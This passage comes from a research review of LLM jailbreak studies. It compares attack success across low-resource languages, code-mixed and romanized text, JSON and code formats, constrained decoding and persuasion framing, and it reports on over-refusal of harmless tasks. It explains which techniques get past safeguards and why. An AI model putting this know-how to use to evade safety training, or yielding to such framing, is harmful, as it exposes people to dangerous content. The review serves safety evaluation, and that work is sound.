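In Bengali, the rate fell from 13.3% for GPT-4 in 2023 to 0.8% for GPT-4o on the same requests, although the first study used human judges and the second used a model as the judge. The four open models still had a large gap between English and at least one other language. On HarmBench, models generally gave more harmful answers in languages where their general accuracy was lower (rank correlation −0.70).

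In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested Xhosa, Swahili, Afrikaans and Zulu, which worked best against GPT-4 but was not in Atil and colleagues' study. They sent 47 requests to seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, and labelled the answers by hand. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Across all the models, the share of harmful answers did not differ by a statistically significant amount between languages ($p = 0.089$). But every model had its lowest rate in English, and with so few requests the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

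Longer conversations worked far more often. Marx and Dunaiski translated 55 English conversations in which people had jailbroken models by spreading a harmful request over several messages. These succeeded 73% of the time in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in Zulu and 46% in Xhosa. Translation therefore made these jailbreaks less effective, and they succeeded because of how the conversation developed.

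*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) also reports a small gap between English and translated requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to none of 75 HarmBench requests in English and to 35 of 375 translated requests (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Gaikwad interprets the difference from GPT-4's 79% as a sign of two more years of multilingual safety training. That comparison is weak because it compares the average for one language on a small open model with the best of four languages on GPT-4. The drop in Bengali from GPT-4 to GPT-4o is better evidence of progress, at least for OpenAI's models.

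### Mixing languages in one sentence

Many bilingual people switch languages within a sentence. To understand these sentences, a model has to combine words and grammar from both languages, so performing well in each language separately may not be enough. Safety data written in one language at a time may also leave out such sentences.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites one in which blending languages got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 up to 67% of the time and those of GPT-4 up to 40%. Both models are now old. In *Code-Mixed Phonetic Perturbations for Red-Teaming LLMs*, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) tested 460 requests on four smaller models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. Mixing Hindi and English in a single script raised the attack success rate of every model, from between 6% and 68% in English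 to between 25% and 74%. Both versions used the same hypothetical scenarios to present the requests, so the absolute rates include some effect of framing, but the increase can still show the effect of mixing.

The models usually understood the mixed requests, and at least 89% of their non-refusals were relevant. When Aswal and Jaiswal tested an earlier method that combines many languages in one request, only 22% to 44% of non-refusals were relevant. On that test, Mistral 7B had an attack success rate of 40%, although only 22% of its non-refusals were relevant. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, must therefore have counted some off-topic answers as successes, so a high success rate for requests that combine many languages may partly reflect the model's failure to understand them.

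### Informal and romanized spelling

People who write Hindi or Arabic on a phone often use the Latin alphabet and spell words by ear. They respell English words too, such as "dezain" for "design". A reader can recover the word from its sound, but a language model receives different tokens than it would for the standard spelling. It has to identify the word before it can recognize that a request is harmful.

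Aswal and Jaiswal tested the effect of informal spelling separately by adding it to requests that already mixed Hindi and English. The attack success rate rose from 25% to 50% for GPT-4o-mini and from 34% to 63% for Llama 3 8B. When these two models didn't refuse, nearly all of their responses were still relevant. The rate fell by 10 percentage points for Gemma 7B and 6 for Mistral 7B, and only 65% and 74% of their responses were relevant when they didn't refuse. The new spelling helped the attack only on the models that could still process it, as mismatched generalization predicts.

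Filters can also miss informally spelled requests. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 61% of the harmful English requests and 7% of the informally spelled ones. These results cover one pair of languages. The researchers also chose the spellings by hand to get past safeguards, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary text messages.

### Whether other attacks and defences carry over

An attack may fail in English but succeed in another language, or the reverse. Atil and colleagues combined translation with two existing jailbreaks. One changes a request's format by restating it in formal logic, and the other adds a set of rules and a machine-optimized suffix.

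On HarmBench, the logic version raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers in English from 6% to 74%. In Bengali, it lowered the rate from 54% to 31%. Across the six models, English was the safest language for plain requests and the least safe for requests in formal logic. Atil and colleagues suggest that models are better at interpreting unusual notation in languages they know well. However, their rates do not separate refusals from invalid answers, so the lower rate in Bengali may be due more to the model misunderstanding requests than to it refusing them.

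The second attack's success varied less predictably across languages. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no harmful answers in English, but gave them to between 44% and 48% of requests in Chinese, Turkish and Swahili. For GPT-4o, the rates were 15% in English, 5% in Turkish and 82% in Bengali. Plain requests generally succeed more often in low-resource languages, but the attacks changed how the languages ranked. Lemofouet and colleagues nonetheless summarize this study as showing that low-resource languages remain more vulnerable to both attacks.

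Defences also worked unevenly across models and languages. Atil and colleagues first told the models to check their own answers for harm. Against the logic attack, this cut GPT-4o's harmful answers by 67% to 94%, depending on the language. With Qwen2.5 7B and plain English requests, however, the rate of harmful answers rose from 11.5% to 27.5%. The check helped the stronger models more, probably because they follow instructions better. Languages that were less safe before the check usually stayed less safe after it.

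The second defence was a small filter trained on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to plain requests. On other models' answers to plain requests, the best version caught 89% of the bad answers, but only 55% of the answers it flagged were bad. It worked better on answers to the two jailbreaks, where bad answers are much more common and a flag is therefore more likely to be right.

### Errors from translation, judges and labels

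Machine translation can change or lose the meaning of a request, and the model then answers a different question. Marx and Dunaiski tried to avoid this by translating each request back into English and keeping only those that closely matched the original. This left 47 of 314 single requests and 55 of 537 conversations, which may be simpler than the ones they discarded.

Marx and Dunaiski also asked native speakers to correct the opening messages and continue the conversations. The success rate rose from 49% to 62% in Zulu and from 46% to 58% in Xhosa, which they attribute to better translation. But it also rose from 73% to 88% in English, where there was no translation to improve. The speakers could adapt each message to the model's last answer, which may explain much of the gain. The human sessions also used only three of the seven models.

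Judges can introduce even larger errors. Atil and colleagues and Gaikwad both tested Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench's standard requests. Atil and colleagues found harmful answers to 54% of the requests in Bengali and 45% in Swahili, while Gaikwad found 8% and 4%. Gaikwad used only 50 of these requests, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a gap. Atil and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. Gaikwad used Llama Guard 3 1B, a much smaller model, and didn't check its labels with native speakers. Differences in translation may also have contributed.

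Model judges have especially great difficulty recognizing some kinds of harm outside English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a test in 28 languages in which the judges struggled with harm that depends on context, such as subtle insults. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) compares the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, because in free-form answers a safety failure is hard to separate from a grammatical failure in a language the model handles poorly. This method isolates the model's preference but does not show whether the model could have written anything useful.

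Papers apply the label "low-resource" inconsistently. Yong and colleagues classify Bengali as mid-resource, while Atil and colleagues classify it as low-resource. Marx and Dunaiski apply the label to any language that makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. They give Afrikaans and Swahili the same share, 0.0095%. Yet the translated conversations worked almost as well in Afrikaans as in English, and less well in Swahili. Afrikaans is closely related to Dutch, so a model can probably read it better than its share of web text suggests. Testing the model's ability in each language directly would be a better guide than the label.

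Test requests translated from English also miss local dangers. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. An English benchmark probably wouldn't include that question, so even a good translation of the benchmark would miss it. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) addresses this by pairing literal translations with locally adapted requests in four African languages.

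The main translation experiments did not measure how often models refused harmless requests, so a low attack success rate in Swahili, for example, could come from a model that refuses nearly everything in that language.

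## Experiments with JSON and code

Asking for JSON or code changes the wording of a request, as translation does, but it often also changes the task and the form of the answer. A single success rate for "structured format" can therefore combine the effects of all three changes.

### Three effects of a format change

If safety training data contains few requests written as data structures or programs, the model may not refuse harmful requests in those formats. This would be an example of mismatched generalization.

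Completing a file may also look like a different task from answering a question. Chat models learn to refuse people who ask harmful questions, but a half-finished file contains no question, and its natural continuation is more of the file. Programmers often use models to complete files, mostly for harmless purposes.

Finally, the required output format may leave no room for a refusal. Models normally refuse in a sentence or two of prose, which won't fit if the answer has to be a number or one of a few fixed labels.

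Each effect would need a different fix. More varied safety training data might help with unfamiliar notation, and examples of refusing partway through a file might help with the model's tendency to complete it. If the output format rules out refusals, developers have to change the software around the model.

In their JSON test, Wei and colleagues requested the format in an ordinary prompt, months before OpenAI offered a setting that enforced it. GPT-4 could have refused in plain English, so its harmful answers show the effect of requesting JSON rather than enforcing it.

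### How software enforces a schema

A schema lists the fields an answer must contain and the type of value each can hold. Models don't always follow a schema when merely instructed to in a prompt. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), a GPT-4 model from 2023 scored below 40% on a test of complex schemas, and a version of GPT-4o trained for the task scored 93%. OpenAI reached 100% by adding constrained decoding, in which software permits only tokens that fit the schema.

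The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what counts as valid text. After each token, it works out which tokens could validly come next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If the model gives token $v$ a probability of $p(v)$, and $V_t$ is the set of tokens allowed at step $t$, the new probability is

$$q(v)=\frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u\in V_t}p(u)}\quad\text{if } v\in V_t,\qquad q(v)=0\quad\text{otherwise.}$$

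In an invented example, a model responding to a harmful request gives a probability of 0.97 to "I", the start of a refusal, and 0.02 to an opening brace. If the schema allows only the brace, its probability rises to 0.02/0.02, or 1. "I" still has the higher probability before the schema is applied, but this has no effect on the first token.

Whether the model can refuse depends on the schema. It could not write a refusal in a field that accepts only numbers. A free-text field could hold one, but the refusal would have to start several tokens into the answer, and safety training mostly teaches refusals that begin immediately.

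### How a model can still refuse

OpenAI and Anthropic both let refusals bypass the schema. OpenAI launched structured outputs with a separate refusal value so that the developer's program can detect when the model has declined. According to OpenAI's current guide, *Structured outputs*, a refusal still has its own field and need not follow the schema. A content filter can also stop an answer partway, leaving incomplete JSON.

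Anthropic's *Structured outputs* states that a refusal message takes precedence over the schema. When the model refuses, the response carries a code that marks the refusal, and its text may not be valid JSON. The schema also doesn't constrain the model's thinking, so a Claude model that reasons before answering can consider in ordinary prose whether to refuse.

Anthropic's documentation is less clear about what produces the refusal. *Handle streaming refusals* attributes the refusal code to separate classifiers that monitor the answer as Claude writes it. When Claude itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. Neither guide explains how Claude would return such a refusal when the schema has no text field.

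Models may refuse less often when they must follow a schema than in ordinary chat, even if they have a documented way to refuse. Measuring the difference would require sending the same harmful requests with and without a schema. People who run open models on their own computers can enforce a schema that leaves no way to refuse. But they can disable refusal more directly by removing the refusal direction, so constrained decoding may add little to the risk from open models.

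### JSON contracts in 12 South Asian languages

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) compared JSON answers with free-form ones in Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. The study gave 45,216 prompts to each of 12 models, including GPT-4o, several Llama models and Sarvam 1, which specializes in Indian languages.

In IndicJR's JSON track (42,636 prompts), the model has to reply with a "contract", a JSON object containing a decision (refuse, comply or abstain) and a justification. In the free-form track (the other 2,580 prompts), the model answers in its own words. The contract is only an instruction in the prompt, and refusal is one of its options, so IndicJR doesn't test what happens when a format leaves no room for a refusal. The contract also has no separate field for the answer, so a model can choose "comply" without doing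 much of the task.

Most of the prompts are harmless tasks based on Wikipedia text, with added wording typical of jailbreaks, such as role play or an instruction to override earlier rules. The rest don't have this wording and are either harmless tasks or harmful requests about chemistry, biology and unauthorized computer access.

The paper's "jailbreak success rate" is the share of wrapped harmless tasks that a model accepts. This differs from the usual attack success rate because a model that summarizes an encyclopedia passage has not given anyone harmful information. The table shows results for six of the models.

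| Model | Plain harmless tasks refused: JSON | Plain harmless tasks refused: free-form | Wrapped harmless tasks accepted: JSON | Wrapped harmless tasks accepted: free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.4% | 0% | 50.8% | 99.5% |
| Grok-4 | 3.6% | 0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
| Command-R | 20.3% | 0% | 78.8% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.7% | 0% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.0% | 0% | 97.8% | 100% |
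| Sarvam 1 | 91.5% | 17% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

The contract raised the number of refusals, but many were of harmless tasks. GPT-4o refused about two-thirds of the plain harmless tasks under the contract and none when it answered in free form. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that the contract itself causes the extra refusals. A likely reason is that it turns every task into a question about whether to refuse.

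The contract did not prevent jailbreaks in the paper's sense, because most models still accepted most of the wrapped tasks. Llama 3.3 70B refused 92% of the plain harmless tasks but accepted 98% of the wrapped ones, so its decisions depended little on whether a task was harmful. The wrappers often included pressure to comply, which may have been enough to change the model's label. Counting only refusals would make the contract look like a safety improvement.

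The results for harmful requests are harder to interpret. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri judged answers with fixed rules rather than a model, searching for planted marker strings and words from a list of unsafe terms. In the JSON track, these appeared in about 2% or less of the answers from ten models, 12% of those from Qwen 1.5 7B and 39% of those from Sarvam 1. The word list can miss harmful answers that avoid the listed words. In the free-form track, which had only 60 harmful requests, between 12% and 21% of answers to them contained no recognizable refusal. The paper defines this measure only for free-form answers, so it doesn't show whether the contract made models refuse more harmful requests.

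Some of the rates must be calculated from different sets of replies. Sarvam 1 has an acceptance rate of 96% on wrapped tasks, but only 19% of its replies followed the contract, and the scoring treats malformed replies as abstentions. The acceptance rate must therefore leave out many of its replies, so comparisons between models are rough. Human annotators checked 600 replies and generally found the automatic labels reliable, but all 600 were replies to wrapped harmless tasks, so the check provides little evidence of how well the rules detect harmful answers.

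IndicJR also compares two types of English wrapper placed around tasks in the 12 languages. Models accepted 68% to 77% of tasks, depending on the language, when the wrapper demanded a particular output format, and 46% to 61% when it told them to override their instructions. The demand for a format worked better on 11 of the 12 models. Asking for a format is ordinary, whereas an order to ignore instructions looks like an attack, so the difference may simply show that models recognize familiar attack wording.

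Writing the tasks in the Latin alphabet reduced average acceptance under the contract from 76% to 42%. The drop was largest in Urdu, from 80% to 37%, and smallest in Tamil, from 68% to 45%. Informal spelling helped some of Aswal and Jaiswal's attacks, which used harmful requests. These IndicJR tasks were harmless, so lower acceptance may mean only that the models understood fewer of them.

### Refusing to explain but agreeing to write code

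A request in plain English can still ask for an unusual kind of answer, such as code. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 sets of prompts that ask for malicious code. It distinguishes content safety, which concerns harmful explanations in ordinary language, from code safety, which concerns programs that would do harm when run.

Young and Moody report that 13 models specialized for coding refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but fewer requests for matching harmful code. The gap in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. These figures come from their unpublished companion study, so readers cannot yet check its prompts, models or scoring.

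If the figures are right, coding models may refuse harmful requests for code less often than requests for explanations because their programming examples included few refusals, or because a request for malware looks like routine work. Unfamiliar notation in the request is unlikely to be the main cause, since people usually ask for both explanations and programs in ordinary sentences. The gap also seems avoidable, because a model that refuses nearly all the explanations and has a gap of 4.5 points must also refuse most of the code.

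The comparison depends on how closely the requests match. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), an earlier release by the same researchers, contains 1,554 requests for code but only 388 requests for knowledge in its comparison set. If the companion study used these sets, its "matching" requests are probably similar in subject rather than paired one to one. Differences in topic or in how openly the prompts state a harmful aim could then explain part of the gap.

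Language models seem to reliably tell requests for code from requests for knowledge. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five models sort 6,675 prompts into these two categories, and at least four of the five agreed on 95% of the prompts. An earlier panel of five different models had labeled 3,133 of the same prompts, and the two panels' labels matched on 94% of those. These agreement rates don't measure how a coding model responds to either kind of request.

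The expanded collection also illustrates the problem of matching. Four of its eight sources consist almost entirely of code requests and supply about 60% of the collection's code requests. A model that refused code requests less often might be reacting to how those sources word their prompts rather than to the code format.

Young and Moody argue that coding models should refuse more readily than general chat models, because malicious code can run as written, while a person still has to act on an explanation. In the reported results, coding models refuse less readily. Refusing more explanations would not correct this, and *A Validated Prompt Bank* warns that blocking security knowledge can hurt teaching, research and defence.

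### Completing code that already exists

Some of the reviewed test sets supply code in the prompt, which comes closer to testing file completion. RMCBench tested 11 models on 473 prompts. The models refused 40% of the prompts that described the malicious program in words, but only 12% of those that supplied existing code to work on. This is consistent with models treating file completion as a different kind of task. But supplying code also changes the notation of the request, and may state the harmful purpose less openly.

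JAWS-Bench tested seven models as coding agents, which can read and edit files. The agents accepted 61% of harmful written requests in an empty workspace. When they had to complete a partly written malicious program, attacks succeeded about 71% of the time with a single file and 75% with several files. The tasks differed between the three settings, so the files alone may not explain the increase.

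RedCode found the opposite pattern in 19 models, with agents rejecting risky instructions more often when they were written as code than in ordinary language. Code can make explicit a dangerous operation that a sentence leaves vague, so putting a request into code doesn't always hide the harm. These test sets show that models can resist harmful requests in one notation and still be vulnerable to them in another, though the safer notation differs between test sets.

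Comparing rates across the sets is risky because they measure different things. One set, for example, uses innocent-looking requests and measures how often the model's code contains a link to a scam site. None of the 13 sets comes with a standard statistic for agreement between raters on its refusal labels. In one of the better checks, for MalwareBench, GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels about 80% of the time.

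### Separating the effects

Most of these comparisons change several things at once, and none isolates an output that leaves no room for a refusal.

| Comparison | Notation of the request | Task | Room for a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: ordinary answer or JSON | Nearly the same | Same question | Less, but not enforced |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri: free-form answer or contract | Nearly the same | Adds a decision about refusing | Explicit refusal option |
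| Young and Moody: explanation or code | Usually ordinary language for both | Explaining or programming | Not restricted by software |
| RMCBench: description or existing code | Changes | Writing or modifying a program | Not restricted by software |
| RedCode: ordinary language or code | Changes | Same kind of risky action | Not restricted by software |

A better experiment would use one set of harmful requests and change one feature at a time. To test notation, researchers could rewrite each request as structured data but let the model answer freely. To test file completion, they could compare a direct question with a file that states the same aim just as openly. To test the effect of a refusal option, they could enforce the same schema with and without one. Harmless versions of each request would show whether a format makes the model better at recognizing harm or just more likely to refuse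 requests in general.

The experiment would also need to check whether the answers could help someone do harm. OpenAI's guide warns that a model always tries to fill in the schema and may invent content when the input is unrelated to it. A completed form can therefore look like a successful jailbreak even when its contents are useless.

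## Experiments with persuasion and stated purposes

Persuasive framing keeps a request in ordinary language, so unfamiliar words or notation are unlikely to explain why a model gives a harmful answer. Instead, the added text may make the request look harmless, give the model a reason to answer despite the harm, or change what is being requested.

### Kinds of framing

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science and grouped them into 13 strategies. Giarrusso and colleagues condensed these into six persuasion categories and put role play, fiction and benign pretexts in a separate family. The main kinds of persuasion differ in what the model would have to accept as true or take into account.

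| Framing | What the user adds | How it might justify an answer, if true |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The approval of an expert or official | Someone competent has judged the answer acceptable |
| Evidence or logic | Facts or an argument | The benefits outweigh the harm |
| Emotion or relationship | Distress, praise, a favour or a shared identity | The user deserves sympathy or loyalty |
| Urgency | A deadline or an emergency | Refusing or delaying would do harm |
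| Professional purpose | A job or research project | The user is less likely to misuse the answer |
| Fiction or role play | A story, character or game | The text is meant as entertainment |

Only some of these claims affect how dangerous an answer is. A genuine research job makes misuse less likely, though a model usually can't check whether the job exists. Even sincere praise is no reason to reveal dangerous information, and accurate instructions still work when a fictional character gives them. Complying more often after a compliment is therefore a clearer mistake than complying more often after the user mentions a relevant job.

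People without special training can easily come up with pretexts. In Giarrusso and colleagues' exercise, 36 of the 48 students tried one, and pretexts were the only technique that succeeded at least once on all nine tasks.

### Forty techniques in 2024

Zeng and colleagues trained a model to rewrite harmful requests using a given persuasion technique. They tested GPT-3.5 on 33,600 rewrites of 42 requests, which covered 14 kinds of risk. GPT-3.5 refused all the plain requests but complied with some rewrites for each kind of risk. Logical arguments and cited authorities were among the most effective techniques, while threats generally did worse. A technique that worked well on one subject could work poorly on another, so Zeng and colleagues concluded that blocking particular techniques would not be enough.

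Their best-known figures come from another test, which used 50 requests from AdvBench. They tried one technique after another on each request until GPT-4, acting as judge, gave an answer the highest score for harmfulness. Within ten trials, they succeeded on 92% of requests with Llama 2 7B, 94% with GPT-3.5 and 92% with GPT-4.

Each trial could include all 40 techniques, so ten trials allowed up to 400 prompts per request. If every prompt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 0.6% would produce the 92% success rate. A few techniques did far better than that in the larger test on GPT-3.5, working in over 60% of rewrites for certain kinds of risk.

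With three trials, the success rates were 68% for Llama 2, 86% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for GPT-4, but 0% for Claude 1 and Claude 2. Zeng and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to persuade because they understand the appeals better. The evidence for this is thin, since three trials succeeded on only one more request with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher success rate after ten. The Claude results show that some models already resisted this kind of framing in 2023.

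### The Wharton experiments

Zeng and colleagues compared persuasive prompts with plain ones, which also differ in length and detail. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) controlled for such differences more closely. It tested the seven principles of persuasion developed by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was on the research team. For each principle, the team wrote one prompt that used it and another of similar length, tone and context that did not. For example, the authority prompt mentioned a famous AI developer, and its control mentioned someone with no knowledge of AI.

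Researchers held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, asking it either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic. The model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones. In 70,000 conversations using other insults and drugs, the average gain from persuasion fell from 39 to 28 percentage points.

A pilot with the larger GPT-4o covered 49 combinations of request and principle. GPT-4o always complied with the control in 12 of them, and never complied with either the control or the persuasive version in another 10. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

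The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. The requests concerned six regulated substances, including an opioid and a stimulant. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

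The table gives compliance with the control prompt, then with the persuasive prompt.

| Principle | Insult, 2025 | Lidocaine, 2025 | Six substances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority (an expert is involved) | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment (a milder request comes first) | 18.8% → 100% | 0.7% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking (praise) | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% | 19% → 26% |
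| Reciprocity (a favour to the model) | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity (time is short) | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof (others do it) | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% | 23% → 45% |

In a 2025 experiment, compliance varied even more among the control prompts than among the persuasive ones. GPT-4o mini complied with the lidocaine request 0.7% of the time when the control was the bare question, and 99.9% of the time when the control added a remark about humanity and a polite request for a favour. Neither control used a principle of persuasion, so ordinary wording could matter more than any of the principles.

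In the published examples from 2026, the control prompt for commitment is again the bare question, and models complied with it 47% of the time. They complied with the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity more often than with the matched controls, but less often than with the bare question.

Some prompts also changed more than the persuasion principle being tested. The commitment prompts put a full answer to a related question earlier in the conversation, which gave the model an example to imitate. In the published scarcity example from 2026, both versions are JSON requests, so the scarcity results may combine framing with a format change. Meincke and colleagues warn against using either study to rank the principles, because the effects depend heavily on wording.

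The overall rates don't show how often these models usually comply with dangerous requests. For the 2026 study, the researchers chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with, so compliance could rise or fall. The lidocaine question and the request for an insult were also much less serious than many requests in safety tests.

### Comparing principles across models

In most other comparisons, too, no principle worked best on every model. Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, applied Cialdini's principles to 520 AdvBench requests and tested them on six open models. Authority had the most influence on Gemma 3 and Phi-4 but the least on Llama 3. Reciprocity had the least influence on five of the six models. Another model wrote the persuasive versions of the requests, so a principle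 may have ranked low because that model expressed it badly.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) also found differences between models, including GPT-5, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Social proof accounted for 18.1% of successful attacks and unity for 10.4%. If all seven persuasion principles had contributed equally, each would have accounted for 14.3%. The benchmark measures whether text on a web page can divert an agent from its task, so it offers little evidence about whether models refuse harmful requests.

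Persuasion can also have a much larger effect in a single test than on average. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* describes one test from the 2026 study in which a claimed family tie, an appeal to unity, raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%. Across all three models and six substances, appeals to unity raised average compliance from 23% to 45%.

Newer models aren't always harder to persuade. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, sent one persuasive version of each of 7,826 harmful requests to three Claude models. Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 3.00% of the requests, Fable 5 to 0.42%, and its successor, Fable 5.1, to 7.63%. Franco used a newer model to write the prompts for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. The three models differed most in how they responded to framing.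 Their results were closer under an automated search that revised its prompts based on the answers, which succeeded at rates between 5.0% and 8.8%.

Zeng and colleagues found a rate of 0% for Claude 2, lower than Fable 5.1's, even though they allowed many more tries. The two sets of requests are too different for this to show a decline in resistance to persuasion. Franco's set includes categories such as psychological manipulation, where persuasion worked 45.6% of the time on Fable 5.1.

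### Misjudging the harm or answering despite it

Framing might work because the model classifies the request as benign. Or the model might still detect the harm but comply because the framing strengthens the case for helping, as the theory of competing objectives predicts.

A simple rule shows why the answers alone can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose a model refuses whenever

$$h-b>t$$

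where $h$ is how harmful the request seems to the model, $b$ is the strength of its reasons to help, and $t$ is a fixed threshold. In an invented example, a plain request has $h=8$ and $b=3$, and the threshold is 4. The difference is 5, so the model refuses. If a cover story lowers $h$ to 6, the difference falls to 3 and the model answers. If the story leaves $h$ at 8 but raises $b$ to 5, the difference is also 3, and the model gives the same answer.

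A warning in the answer doesn't prove that the model detected a danger, since it may add one just because texts on that subject usually do. Asking the model afterwards whether the request was harmful has a similar problem, because its reply is new text that may not reflect how it processed the original request.

Meincke and colleagues found that models sometimes named the tactic in their written reasoning, such as an attempt at flattery. Interviewed for *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), Meincke and Shapiro added that compliance drops sharply when a newer model detects a tactic. Models can therefore recognize some appeals as manipulation. But when a model complies without mentioning harm in its reasoning, it may have missed the harm or simply not written about it. Researchers would need to measure the model's activations to tell which.

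If a stated purpose is true, accepting it may be the right decision. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews with people who had used chatbots for mental health support, many of whom said the models had misread their intentions as risky. They described feeling frustrated, insulted or watched. Users and mental health professionals in the study wanted models to ask clarifying questions before refusing, though they recognized the trade-offs.

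### Whether a model can be persuaded

"Persuasion" may be only a human metaphor for what happens in these experiments. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues cite a definition of persuasion as a deliberate attempt to change someone's beliefs, values or attitudes while leaving that person free to choose. Counting harmful answers doesn't show that a model has beliefs or that a prompt changed them. The model may be continuing a pattern from its training text, in which people often agree after someone mentions an expert.

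Meincke and colleagues propose much the same mechanism. In their view, training text contains many passages in which credentials come before acceptance, so mentioning credentials makes a compliant reply more probable. Fine-tuning may strengthen the effect, because human raters tend to reward polite and cooperative answers. They call this behaviour "parahuman", meaning that models act as if they had human motives, without implying consciousness or feelings. Their definition of persuasion includes changing behaviour as well as beliefs, so on this view a model can be persuaded through pattern matching.

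Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that citing a survey of people made models more likely to comply, while citing a survey of AIs had no effect. A model might behave this way because it has absorbed human social norms, or merely because it continues familiar text and people rarely write about deferring to the opinions of AIs.

Other results fit the human comparison less well. Meincke and colleagues note that the effects in their 2025 study were about ten times larger than is typical in social science experiments. None of Cialdini's principles explains why two supposedly neutral prompts produced compliance rates of 0.7% and 99.9%. The commitment principle is based on people's desire to be consistent, but a model could produce the same result by copying the form of its previous answer. The experiments show that certain social cues can make harmful answers more likely, but they have not shown that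 these cues work on models for the same reasons they work on people.

### Repeated tries, softer requests and lenient judges

Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of its seven persuasive versions worked, but gave the plain request only one try. A fairer comparison would give the plain request seven tries too. If one try succeeds on an average share $p$ of requests, seven independent tries can succeed on at most $1-(1-p)^7$ of them. The third column below shows this upper limit, calculated from their results for plain requests.

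| Model | Plain request, one try | Plain request, seven tries (upper limit) | Any of seven persuasive versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 78% | 71.7% |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 10% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 79% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 14% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 81% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 5% | 29.4% |

For Vicuna, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, repeated tries could explain the whole gain. The true figures for seven plain tries may be much lower than the limit, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. For the other three models, the persuasive versions succeeded more often than seven independent plain tries could. Repeated tries can't explain the Wharton results either, because those studies compared average compliance across equal numbers of control and persuasive conversations.

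Experiments on persuasion also need to test plain requests, because some models answer those too, and a high success rate for persuasive prompts alone can overstate the effect of persuasion. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found that plain harmful questions often worked on three open models, especially in Indian languages. Persuasion still raised the success rate substantially for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B.

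Rewriting can also make a request less harmful. One of Zeng and colleagues' published examples asks for a high-level description of the chemistry behind a type of weapon rather than instructions for making one. In one pair of prompts in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), a small change, replacing the words that signalled a crime with vague ones, changed the model's response from a safety refusal to a request for clarification. A judge that sees only the softened request may count a reasonable answer to it as a jailbreak. Zeng and colleagues reduced this risk by judging answers against the original request. The Wharton studies largely avoided it by asking for the same thing in the control and persuasive prompts.

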